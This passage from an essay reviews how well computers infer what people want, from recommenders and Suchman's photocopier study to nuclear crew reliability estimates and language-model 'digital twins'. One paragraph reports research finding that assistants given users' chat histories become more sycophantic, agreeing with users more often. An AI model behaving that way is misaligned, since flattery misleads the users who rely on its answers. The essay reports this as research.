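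Predictions of that quality can be very useful when the customer sees a screen full of films and needs to like only one. In 2015 Netflix's Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours customers watched. Nearly everything customers see on the screen is a recommendation, so the figure doesn't measure how much less they would have watched without recommendations. It does show that a company can build a successful product on guesses about users that are often wrong. Netflix can also constantly check its guesses against what people watch, whereas the designers of the Office Assistant had no comparable record of what users had been trying to do.

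What people watch or buy is still an imperfect guide to what they want. Someone who buys a toy for a nephew will get suggestions for more toys, and customers can only choose from what the program shows them. The Excel experts mistook the effect of their own advice for evidence that they had guessed correctly. A recommender that learns from clicks on its own suggestions can repeat this error on a much larger scale.

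### Assistants that remember

Chatbots built on language models have an advantage over Grundy and Lumiere because users tell the chatbots what they want in ordinary sentences, which is close to what Self recommended. Since 2025 the leading assistants have also been able to use information from earlier conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, and Google and Anthropic introduced similar features later that year. The software stores notes about the user or searches old conversations, then adds whatever seems relevant to the text that the model is given before it answers.

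Remembering what users have said turned out to be tractable. LongMemEval, a test published by Wu and colleagues in 2024, has 500 questions about facts scattered through long chat histories, including facts that later changed. Commercial assistants did poorly on it at first. In December 2025 Latimer and colleagues reported a memory system that answered 91% correctly, and in February 2026 the software company Mastra reported about 95%.

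Using the information well is harder. In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models long histories of a person whose tastes and circumstances changed, and asked them to pick the reply that suited the person now. The best models of early 2025 chose correctly only about half the time. Current models are much stronger and probably do better. The people in the test were invented, so their histories were likely tidier than real ones.

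Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) and compared how models answered with and without that history. Most of the models were more likely to agree with the user when they had the history, and a short stored profile of the user often increased agreement the most. Participants said the models had inferred their political views correctly only about half the time.

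Long-term memory therefore eases the shortage of evidence about each user, but it doesn't remove the other old obstacles. A user who asks for three vegetarian recipes may be a vegetarian or may have a vegetarian guest, and remembering the requests for a year won't show which. An assistant can ask, and a question in the middle of a conversation is far less disruptive than an animated paperclip was in the middle of a letter. Mistakes become serious again when the assistant acts without asking, for example by ordering the food. If a wrong order does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, Horvitz's rule requires 90% confidence before the assistant places it.

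## How much of a user's situation can a computer sense?

The Office Assistant had to guess from people's typing and clicking what they wanted. An obvious remedy was to give programs more evidence about what was going on around them. To study what a machine misses, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had already filmed first-time users of a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) analyses the recordings almost word by word. The report became a book in 1987, and Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls it a landmark challenge to AI's assumptions.

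### Suchman's copier

The copier was large and complicated, so its designers added a computer to instruct people as they worked. Users first answered questions about the original and the copies they wanted. The computer used the answers to select a plan, then displayed the plan's instructions on a screen a few at a time. It had no camera or microphone. Its sensors registered button presses, the opening and closing of covers, and paper in the automatic feeder, but they couldn't detect whether anything was on the glass.

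After each change, the program started from the last step of the plan and worked back to a requirement that the copier did not yet meet, then displayed the instruction for meeting it. PLANEX had skipped completed steps in a similar way when Shakey ran errands. The method often worked. When two users repeated a job at a reduced size, the cover over the glass was already closed, so the program could go straight to "Press the Start button" without any record of their first attempt.

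The same two users later wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The feeder that made two-sided copies took only loose sheets, so they first copied each page on the glass to make a loose master copy. They ran the master through the feeder, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they decided to run it through again.

| What the users said and did | What the copier registered | What the screen displayed |
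|---|---|---|
| Left the job described as "bound", because they still wanted copies of a bound document | A request to copy a bound document | How to raise the lid and copy a bound page |
| Expected the program to move on "after it realizes that we've done all that", and waited | Nothing | The same instruction |
| Opened the job description, decided against changing it and chose "Proceed" | The same request | The same instruction |
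| Lifted the lid and put it down again: "Maybe it'll think we're done" | Lid opened, then closed | The next instruction, then the earlier one again |
| Went back and answered "no" to the question of whether the original was bound | A new job, with loose sheets | The job description |

The users' description matched their overall aim but not the step they had reached. The program kept no record of the master copy, and the users had no way to tell the program about it. Suchman notes that their trick with the lid would have worked if they had opened and closed the cover over the glass.

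Suchman could follow what the users were doing because she heard them talk and saw where they looked and pointed. The copier could sense none of this, and she compared its access to their behaviour to looking "through a key-hole". The users also misread the copier because they applied the habits of conversation to it, taking a new instruction as a sign that their last action was right. One pair closed the whole lid instead of a smaller cover beneath it, which returned the copier to an earlier state. The screen displayed the earlier instruction again, and they took it for the next step.

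Another user put one page of a longer document into the feeder and got four copies. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, and looked at the screen. A person standing beside her would have realised that she had more pages and didn't know the feeder took them all at once. The screen showed only that the copies had been made, and she took that to mean yes.

Suchman concluded that people understand each other by noticing and repairing misunderstandings, not by predicting each other reliably. In her view, a plan is a rough guide that people fill in as they go, so a program that treats the plan as a description of their behaviour will lose track of them. She chose tasks known to give newcomers trouble and did not count how often things went wrong. Her study is therefore good evidence of how such misunderstandings arise, but it doesn't show how many of them better sensors would prevent.

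### Context as a list of variables

By about 2000, sensors had become cheap enough for researchers to try giving computers more information about the user's situation, in a field they called *context-aware computing*. Lieberman and Selker (2000) counted as context everything that affects a computation except its explicit input and output. They argued that asking users for explicit input slows them down and interrupts their thinking, but admitted that wrong guesses are annoying. Microsoft Word, for instance, sometimes capitalised the word after an abbreviation, and when the user changed it back, Word capitalised it again. They suggested using more context to fix this, so that the program would detect the user's correction and store the abbreviation.

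A programmer can't work out which facts to store from a definition of context that covers everything. Dourish's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* collects the narrower definitions researchers used in practice. Most were lists of things a sensor or database could supply, such as location, time, noise, lighting and the identity of people nearby. A phone built on such a list might store "meeting room, four people, quiet" and apply a rule that silences it in meetings.

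That rule is wrong for someone who is waiting for a hospital to call. Adding "expecting an urgent call" to the list would still leave it incomplete because, as Dreyfus argued, no list of facts captures the background people bring to a situation.

Dourish objects that such definitions assume designers can settle in advance which facts count as context, and that the same facts will count on every occasion. Suppose two people are discussing a book. The place where they are sitting is only background until one of them remarks that it is too public for this conversation. Their location then becomes relevant, although it hasn't changed. Similarly, the fact that the original was bound mattered in the first half of the copying job but not in the second. Dourish concludes that people establish what is relevant in the course of the activity.

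The computer scientist Saul Greenberg likewise called context "a dynamic construct", in a paper that Salvador and Anderson quote. He doubted that designers could list the situations in which a program would be used, or use sensors to tell which one applied. Kirsh (2001), in *The Context of Work*, added that an office worker's context includes the state of the task, people's concepts and their relations with colleagues, as well as where people and things are.

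Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that a heating system can measure a room's temperature but can't determine when the room is too hot. Someone who has just been for a run wants it cooler than usual, and two people who share a house may disagree. A thermostat works because the occupants choose the temperature. It also displays the set temperature, so if the setting is reasonable but the room is sweltering, they can tell that something has broken.

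Bellotti and Edwards wanted every system that acts on its inferences to show users what it has inferred, how it did so, and what it is doing in response. Users could then overrule a mistake. The copier had no such display, and its users needed several attempts to discover that the program was still treating their original as bound.

Designers can also avoid the need for guessing by reorganising the work so that the computer can capture the information it needs, which Agre (2001) calls the "capture model". For example, warehouse staff scan every box. The copier's designers could have added a button marked "master copy finished". This suits predictable work, but somebody has to foresee which facts the computer will need, and the staff have to do the extra scanning or button-pressing.

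### Is this a bad moment to interrupt?

The critics argued mainly from examples, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured how well sensors could judge one narrow aspect of a person's situation, how interruptible they were. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) used 602 hours of video and sound from the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted the administrator to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 ("highly interruptible") to 5 ("highly non-interruptible"). This produced 672 ratings, 32% of them 5s. The researchers also recorded a 5 when an administrator heard the prompt but didn't answer, usually because of a visitor or a telephone call.

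Forty people then watched recordings of the 15 or 30 seconds before a rating and guessed the rating. For the computer models, assistants went through the recordings and noted 24 kinds of event, such as talking, typing or using the telephone. This let the researchers learn which sensors would be useful before they built any. They trained standard machine-learning programs on nine-tenths of the ratings, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until they had used every rating for testing.

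| | Is the rating a 5 or not? | Exact rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Human judges | 76.9% | 30.7% |
| Model using only whether anyone is talking | 75.9% | – |
| Model using five sensors that are easy to build | 79.2% | – |
| Best model | 82.4% | 51.5% |

The judges saw a slightly smaller set of moments, for which always giving the most common answer would have scored 70.6% on the coarser judgment and 29.4% on the exact rating. They therefore did no better than chance on the exact rating. In half of all their guesses, they rated the occupant as more available than the occupant had reported. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt someone tend to see that person as interruptible. The most confident judges were no more accurate than the rest.

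The models had an advantage because they learned from the same four people's ratings, whereas the judges were watching strangers. The researchers also chose the best models' inputs by trying out combinations on this data, which tends to inflate accuracy. When they chose inputs by a method that didn't depend on the model, the models only matched the judges. Even so, a model still reached 76.9% when a simple sound detector, using a microphone next to a noisy computer fan, replaced the assistants' notes about talking. Its other inputs were the time of day and the notes on telephone, keyboard and mouse use.

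Dourish's objection has little force here because the researchers had fixed the question before they chose the sensors. They needed only one of two answers, not a description of the office that would serve every purpose, and people's behavior usually shows which answer is right. It is considered rude to interrupt someone who is talking, so an outsider can often judge whether to interrupt without knowing what the person is thinking. The 30 most informative measurements all concerned talking or the telephone. The occupants' ratings also gave the programs hundreds of correct answers to learn from.

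Some of this success depended on the setting. All four occupants had similar jobs and private offices, and a microphone in an open-plan office would pick up everyone's conversations. A later study with real sensors in ten workers' offices supported the findings. However, a general rating doesn't show whether a particular interruption is worthwhile, since even someone who answers 5 would want to be told about a fire in the building.

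Fogarty and colleagues therefore proposed combining the models with estimates of a message's importance. A phone might show a caller that the other person seems busy and let the caller decide whether to go ahead. At 82% accuracy, a system that judged 20 calls a day would get three or four wrong, which is tolerable if a mistake only delays a call but not if it blocks one.

### What assistants can see now

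Today's assistants can sense far more of a user's situation than the copier could. Some can read a computer's screen and operate the computer, look through a phone's camera, or search years of messages. OSWorld, a test that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, sets 369 tasks on a real computer. People completed 72% of them, and the best program at the time completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. Programs can therefore read the state of a screen well enough to work with it. But every task comes with a written instruction, so the test doesn't measure whether a program can work out what somebody wants.

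Shaikh and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz, who also worked on Lumiere, came closer to that in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). Their system read 18 people's email and wrote statements about each person, with a confidence rating for every statement. The participants judged about 76% of the statements accurate, and the confidence ratings were a good guide to which ones were accurate.

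Predicting what people will do next is harder. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), Shaikh and colleagues used a month of phone activity from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. Their model's predictions matched the user's next action well 17% of the time, or 26% when the model was most confident. That is impressive given that a user could do thousands of different things. In the earlier example of Horvitz's rule, either rate would justify showing a small button, which needed 11% confidence, but not an interruption, which needed 75%. The Carnegie Mellon models did much better with a third as much recording and far cruder data, because they had only two answers to choose from.

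AI systems have had difficulty using long camera recordings. In the EgoLife project, published in 2025, six people wore camera glasses for a week, and AI systems answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened. The best systems answered little more than a third correctly, though current models probably do better.

An assistant with a camera and a microphone could probably have prevented most of the trouble users had with the copier in Suchman's study. It would have recorded the master copy coming out and the users saying they had finished that part. Suchman worked out what they were doing from the same kind of evidence. But she had encouraged people to work in pairs because partners explain themselves to each other, and someone alone at a copier gives fewer clues.

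Letting users talk to the machine may matter more than giving it a camera. The users Suchman studied learned that telling the copier something never helped, because it registered only their actions. Telling a current assistant "we've already made the master copy" would be enough to correct it. People can then repair misunderstandings, which Suchman thought successful communication depended on.

More sensing doesn't help when the user's situation depends on a decision nobody has made yet. If two people disagree about the heating, a complete record of their house won't contain the right temperature until they have agreed on one. An assistant may predict the compromise correctly, but the two people still have to accept it. Bellotti and Edwards found that many people were uncomfortable about sharing their notes, and inferred that a system might have to account for who may see the notes and on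 which occasions. Someone may not know whether to share a page until a particular colleague asks for it.

Richer evidence can also make a wrong inference harder to correct. A thermostat displays its target temperature, so a user can see whether the setting is wrong. An assistant that has searched a year of messages can explain its conclusion, but the explanation may omit something that influenced the conclusion, and few users will reread the messages to check.

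People also limit what they allow machines to record. The administrators in the Carnegie Mellon study could stop the recording for half an hour by pressing the space bar. In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen, then postponed it and made it optional after criticism over privacy. An assistant that relies on such records will have the least information about the moments people keep private. In some of those moments, such as a quarrel with a manager, a wrong guess could do a lot of harm.

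## How well can engineers predict what trained operators will do?

Someone using a phone or an office computer can do thousands of things next, but a telephone operator, a reactor crew or an airline pilot has far fewer choices, because their employer sets the task, trains them for it and often writes down the steps. Human factors researchers therefore had a better chance of predicting behaviour than the designers of the Office Assistant did. In one case they correctly predicted a result that nobody at the company involved expected.

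### Project Ernestine

New England Telephone was considering new workstations for the operators who connected collect calls and charged calls to calling cards. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that saving one second per call would be worth $3 million a year. The new workstations filled their screens faster, grouped the common keys together and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls. In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) modeled the operators' work to predict how long calls would take, while the company tested the workstations with real callers.

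An earlier, simpler forecast assumed savings of 0.28 seconds for each keystroke eliminated and 0.88 seconds for the faster screen. It concluded that calls would be 4.1 seconds shorter, saving $12.2 million a year. The 4.1-second estimate looks too high even by the forecast's own method, since the savings listed for individual calls never exceed two seconds. The forecast was also wrong that calls would get shorter, as they became longer.

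The model belonged to a family called GOMS, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell introduced around 1980. The letters stand for the user's goals, the elementary actions ("operators") that achieve them, the methods that combine those actions, and the rules for selecting a method. The original version adds up the times for each action as if people did them one at a time. It predicted 17.85 seconds for one videotaped call that took only 13, because a telephone operator listens, reads and types at the same time.

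Gray and colleagues therefore borrowed the *critical-path method* from project management. The modeller writes down how long each step takes and which steps must finish before it can start. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time, and the call lasts as long as that chain. Some steps in the real models lasted only a few hundredths of a second, but a simplified call with made-up times shows the method.

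| Step | Has to wait for | Old workstation (seconds) | New workstation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line of information appears | Arrival of the call | 0–0.5 | 0–1.1 |
| Operator greets the caller | First line | 0.5–2.0 | 1.1–2.6 |
| Operator presses two function keys | First line | 0.5–1.1 | Not needed |
| Caller reads out a card number and the operator types along | Greeting | 2.0–8.0 | 2.6–8.6 |
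| Operator presses one function key | Card number | Not needed | 8.6–8.9 |
| System checks the card | Last key | 8.0–10.0 | 8.9–10.9 |
| Operator ends the call | Card check | 10.0–10.3 | 10.9–11.2 |

The call takes one fewer keystroke on the new workstation than on the old one but lasts 0.9 seconds longer. The new workstation eliminates two function-key presses, but this saves no time because the operator makes them while greeting the caller. It adds a keystroke at a point where the rest of the call can't continue until the operator presses the key. It also takes 0.6 seconds longer to display the first line, which the operator needs to choose the right greeting.

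The real workstation had both faults. The manufacturer estimated that the first line appeared 0.57 seconds later than before, although the full screen appeared sooner. The designers had also moved the key that ends a call from the far left of the keyboard to the right. Operators used to move their left hand to it while the right hand was still typing, but now the right hand had to finish typing first.

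The model predicted that calls would take 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation. Gray and colleagues made this prediction from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use the new design. In the trial, 24 operators used each design for four months. The operators with new workstations were still learning in the first month. Over the next three months, their calls took 0.65 seconds longer than calls on the old workstations, which would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year.

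Such close agreement was partly luck. When the researchers gave every kind of call equal weight, the difference was 1.05 seconds, and their statistics imply a margin of error of about one second either way. The trial therefore barely established that the new workstation was slower. The model was also much less accurate for individual kinds of call. Its predicted times were off by more than 20% for eight of the 15 kinds, largely because the researchers based each prediction on a single scripted call. In one of these calls, a talkative customer took almost twice as long as usual.

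Even so, the model got the direction right for 12 of the 15 kinds of call, and it explained the result. Callers' speech and the telephone system's delays determined most of a call's length, so no keyboard could have saved much time. In *GOMS Meets the Phone Company*, an earlier paper on the project, Gray, John and colleagues had concluded that the company would have redesigned the task instead of the workstation if the modelling had come first.

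### Reactor crews in simulated accidents

The telephone operators handled hundreds of calls a day and rarely made mistakes. Nuclear engineers, however, need to predict the mistakes crews will make in emergencies, which most crews meet only in training. They use *human reliability analysis*, which estimates the probability that a crew will fail at a particular task. An analyst typically starts from a basic error rate and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, time pressure and training. For example, a basic rate of 1% might be multiplied by five because the task is complex and by two because the crew is under stress, giving 10%.

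These estimates affect how safe a plant appears to be. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 200 years. If the crew fails to isolate 2% of bursts in time, such a failure will happen once in 10,000 years. If the crew fails half the time, it will happen once in 400 years.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported two large tests of such estimates. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first, in which 14 crews of licensed operators faced four simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. The crews did not know which accidents to expect, and the assessors reviewed the analysts' work before seeing the crews' results.

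One team's predictions show how large the errors could be, and that they went in both directions.

| Task | Predicted chance of failure | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a relief valve is leaking within five minutes of closing it | 2.5% | 7 of 7 |
| Reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system in time, despite a faulty pump | 2.5% | 2 of 14 |
| Do the same with the pump working | 0.4% | 1 of 14 |
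| Start emergency cooling before the core is damaged, after missing an earlier deadline | 31% | 0 of 7 |

Chance could explain any one of the last three rows, since each result had a probability of roughly 5% to 7% if the prediction was right. It cannot explain the first row, because if each crew had a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability that all seven would fail is about six in a trillion.

The next steps of the emergency procedure drew the crews' attention away from the valve, and clear signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes had passed. The analysts had assumed that a crew following the correct procedure would have nothing left to work out. Earlier in the same simulated accident, another fault had disabled the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube in a steam generator. Half the crews missed the deadline for isolating the generator, although all eventually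 did so. A second team of analysts had predicted a 2% failure rate. The crews also took different routes through the same written procedures, as Suchman would have expected.

The methods also gave different predictions for the same task. Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest, the rest differed by up to a factor of 100 in the burst-tube accidents and about ten in the others. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator couldn't pick one as the cautious choice.

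In the Norwegian study, a bad prediction could have come from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a second test designed to separate these two causes. Nine teams made predictions, with at least two teams using each of the main methods. Before predicting, they could visit the American plant and interview its trainers. Only four operator crews took part. All four failed the hardest task and three failed the next hardest, but none failed either of the other two (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*).

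The predictions were better this time. Most teams put the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty, and estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. Many teams still underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task. Some of the analysts had taken part in the first study and most knew its results, so the improvement may have come from experience as much as from visiting the plant.

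The NRC also found that teams with similar estimates sometimes disagreed about why a crew would fail. An engineer needs to know the reason to prevent the failure. Liao and colleagues traced many of the differences to decisions the methods left to the analyst, such as how to divide up a task or which category a difficulty belonged in. In the earlier example, an analyst who decides that the allowance for stress already covers the task's complexity will get 2% instead of 10%.

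### Simulated pilots

NASA asked five teams to simulate pilots in detail, each with its own software. Leiden and Best (2005) compare the results in *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety*. Two teams used versions of ACT-R, a psychological theory written as a program. It has separate parts for memory, vision and hand movements, and a central part that carries out one mental step at a time. Another tool, Air MIDAS, simulates an operator with goals, procedures and limited attention, along with the aircraft and its surroundings. All these programs start from theories of how people think, unlike the language models that some researchers now use to imitate people.

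The first task was to explain why pilots took wrong turns while taxiing in poor visibility at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Crews had made 12 major errors in 54 flight simulator trials. The second task was to model how pilots landing at Santa Barbara would use a new display that showed the terrain ahead even in cloud. The display repeated information from the older instruments, so NASA wanted to know where pilots would look.

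One ACT-R team let its simulated pilot learn where to look. The program checked a display more often if doing so had led to useful actions, and less often if checking it took more effort. Copying the order in which real pilots looked at their instruments would have been a poor guide once the cockpit contained a new display. A rule for how people choose where to look has a better chance of carrying over to equipment nobody has used yet.

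The taxiing task was a weaker test than Project Ernestine because the teams received videotapes of the trials and NASA's analysis of the errors before they built their models, and a model can reproduce known errors without being able to predict new ones. The teams could also concentrate on the errors that suited their software. Overall accuracy would not have been a good measure either, since a simulated pilot who never took a wrong turn would have matched at least 42 of the 54 trials.

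### The Pilot's Associate

Other engineers wanted a program to predict what a pilot was about to do during a flight, so that it could help. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force began the Pilot's Associate for fighter aircraft in the 1980s. Merkel (1987) considered a helicopter version in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*. The Army later funded one, the $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

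*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how the helicopter system inferred its crew's intentions. The system stored a network of all the tasks a crew could perform, with the conditions that start and end each one. Before take-off, the staff marked the tasks that made up the mission plan. In flight, the system tracked the crew's progress through the plan by checking the start and end conditions against the pilots' actions and the sensor readings.

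If the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, the program switched to the task for responding to one. No sensor on board could detect rifle fire, so the program also compared the crew's behaviour with stored patterns. If the pilots swerved, swung their weapons round and started using the radio, it inferred that they had met an enemy the sensors had not detected. It could then remove route markings from the map, show known threats instead and zoom in on the area around them.

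This problem was easier than Lumiere's because helicopter crews train for standard procedures and the program had the mission plan before takeoff. Its designers also expected it to make mistakes. Four small buttons showed the current phase of the mission, each pilot's main task and the program's own main task, as the program had inferred them. A pilot who disagreed could press a button to correct it, which users of Suchman's copier could not do.

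In early 1998, eight pilots flew missions with the system in a full simulator. Miller reported their opinions while the engineers were still analysing the performance data. These opinions help show whether pilots would accept such a system, but they don't measure how often it inferred the right intention. Boeing then flew the system in a modified Apache helicopter. According to FlightGlobal, the first flight tested how well the new cockpit worked with the aircraft, at speeds of up to 155 knots.

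Neither associate entered service as a complete system. When the helicopter project ended after six years, the Army and Boeing passed its results to a programme for unmanned combat aircraft, as Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported. Those aircraft carry no pilot whose intentions software would need to infer.

### What is in an operator's head?

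A list of tasks was enough for the Associate, but predicting how people will respond to a situation they have never met requires some idea of what they believe about the machine. Psychologists call this their *mental model*. William Rouse and Nancy Morris's 1986 paper, "On Looking into the Black Box", reviewed the attempts to discover such models. It defined a mental model as what people use to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain what it is doing, and predict what it will do next.

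Rouse and Morris argued that researchers can learn only a limited amount about people's mental models. Researchers can infer a model from what people do, but several different models may produce the same actions. They can also ask people, but much skilled knowledge is hard to put into words, and explaining it may change how people think about the task. Researchers' own ideas of how the machine works also affect which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers.

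Trained operators are easier to predict when the task allows them less freedom. An operator who keeps a moving pointer on a target has to anticipate its movements fairly accurately, so an engineer can assume that a skilled operator's mental model resembles the real machinery. There are many ways to diagnose a fault successfully, so an engineer can infer much less from success about what the operator believes.

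In one example from the Norwegian simulator, the normal water supply to the steam generators failed and crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry, but two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Only three of the ten crews analysed started in time. Two of those three did so because their own actions had raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system too high, and they had not realised how low the water was. Anyone who counted only successes would have credited three crews with understanding the situation, when only one did.

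### What automation leaves to people

A designer who can't predict what operators will do may prefer to replace them with automation. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when something happens that its designers did not plan for.

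Bainbridge argued that automation also makes people worse at that job. Manual skills fade without practice, and operators who rarely control a process learn less about how it responds. They also need to know its current state before they can intervene sensibly, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Experiments had also shown that even motivated people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had this kind of monitoring job.

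Bainbridge's argument also implies that automation can make a model of the operator less reliable. Suppose operators deal with 1,000 events a year, and a model correctly predicts what they do in the 990 routine cases but not in the ten unusual ones, so it is 99% accurate. If designers then automate the routine cases, operators handle only the ten events that the model gets wrong, and they have less practice at handling them. The engineers' evidence for the model then comes from work that operators no longer do.

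Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training. Regular practice in a simulator helps operators maintain their skills, but a simulator can include only the faults its designers have thought of.

### When the predictions can be trusted

Project Ernestine succeeded because its modellers needed to know only which steps a call required, which could overlap and how long a skilled person took over each. They did not have to work out what the telephone operators believed. Earlier laboratory research supplied many of the times, and years of practice had made the operators' methods similar. The nuclear analysts had to predict how crews would interpret missing or contradictory readings, and they made some of their worst errors in situations where crews had the most to interpret.

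NYNEX was also comparing average call times on two workstations, which let many of the model's errors cancel out. The model's average call was about 4% too short for both workstations, which hardly affected the difference between them. Errors on individual kinds of call also partly cancelled out across the whole mix. A nuclear risk assessment often needs the actual probability of one rare failure, so it benefits much less from this cancellation.

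Predictions that failures will be rare are also hard to check. The NRC calculated that no failures in 14 runs is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 13%. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a crew's chance of failure is below 0.1%. They can run enough trials to find tasks that half the crews fail, but seldom enough to confirm that failure on a task is as rare as an analyst predicts.

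Engineers who can build a realistic simulator can sometimes find a way to prevent errors without predicting them. In NASA's taxiing experiments, the researchers also gave crews an experimental navigation display, and the wrong turns almost disappeared. The researchers saw this by watching real pilots use the display, before the five teams had built models to explain the original mistakes.

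## Can language models stand in for people?

Watching real people at work, as NASA's researchers did with pilots, is slow and expensive. A *simulated user* is a language model prompted or trained to answer or act as a given person or group would, and it can complete a thousand tests overnight. Investors have put large sums into the idea. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) notes that one start-up, Simile, raised $100 million, and that others are valued at about $1 billion.

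### Three ways to simulate a person

The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt and then ask a question. A researcher might describe a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican, then ask whether she trusts the press. The model calculates a probability for each possible answer, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. People with the same description get the same probabilities, even if their lives are very different.

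Researchers can also give a language model far more information about a real person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate someone, the program gives a language model that person's whole transcript and tells it to imitate them. Researchers often call this kind of simulation of one person a *digital twin*.

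Developers can train a language model on records of what people did instead of changing the prompt. The best-known example is Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists successors trained on social surveys and social media.

### What the 85% is a percentage of

Park and colleagues became known for finding that their simulated people were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is relative to how consistently people answer the survey themselves. Participants who retook it two weeks later changed some of their answers. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation that scores 85% has matched 68% of that person's answers.

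A revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for 150 questions whose answers the researchers withheld from the model. The last column divides each raw figure by 79.5%.

| Method | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 76% |
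| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers makes weak methods look strong. Giving everyone the same answer to a question scores 75% on this measure, and adding demographic descriptions barely improved on that. The interviews helped more, partly because they contained direct answers to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

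The interviews didn't help predict participants' choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

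Suppose five people rate a new app from 1 to 7, and a model simulates each of them.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Simulated rating | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The averages match, but the simulated ratings are off by an average of two points per person, which is no better than guessing 4 for everyone. The correlation between the real and simulated ratings is 0.28, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The simulation also understates how much people differ. Two of the five people love the app and two hate it, but a company that saw only the simulated ratings would think nobody felt strongly about it.

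Peng and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale. They built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and the twins in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 94% of the outcomes.

The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is a perfect match. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers helped the model rank people, since the correlation was only 0.15 when the model had demographics alone. Twins can correctly show that Dev likes the app more than Ana does and still get both ratings wrong.

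These results probably differ from Park's partly because the questions were different. Park and colleagues asked about attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family, which the interviews and surveys had covered in general terms. Peng and colleagues asked about newer subjects, such as hiring algorithms. They mostly used GPT-4.1, an older model, but none of the alternatives they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall.

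### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1. The researchers trained it further on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, all rewritten as text. They then tested whether it could predict the next choice of people whose data it had not been trained on, given their earlier choices. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted choices well when the researchers replaced an experiment's cover story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

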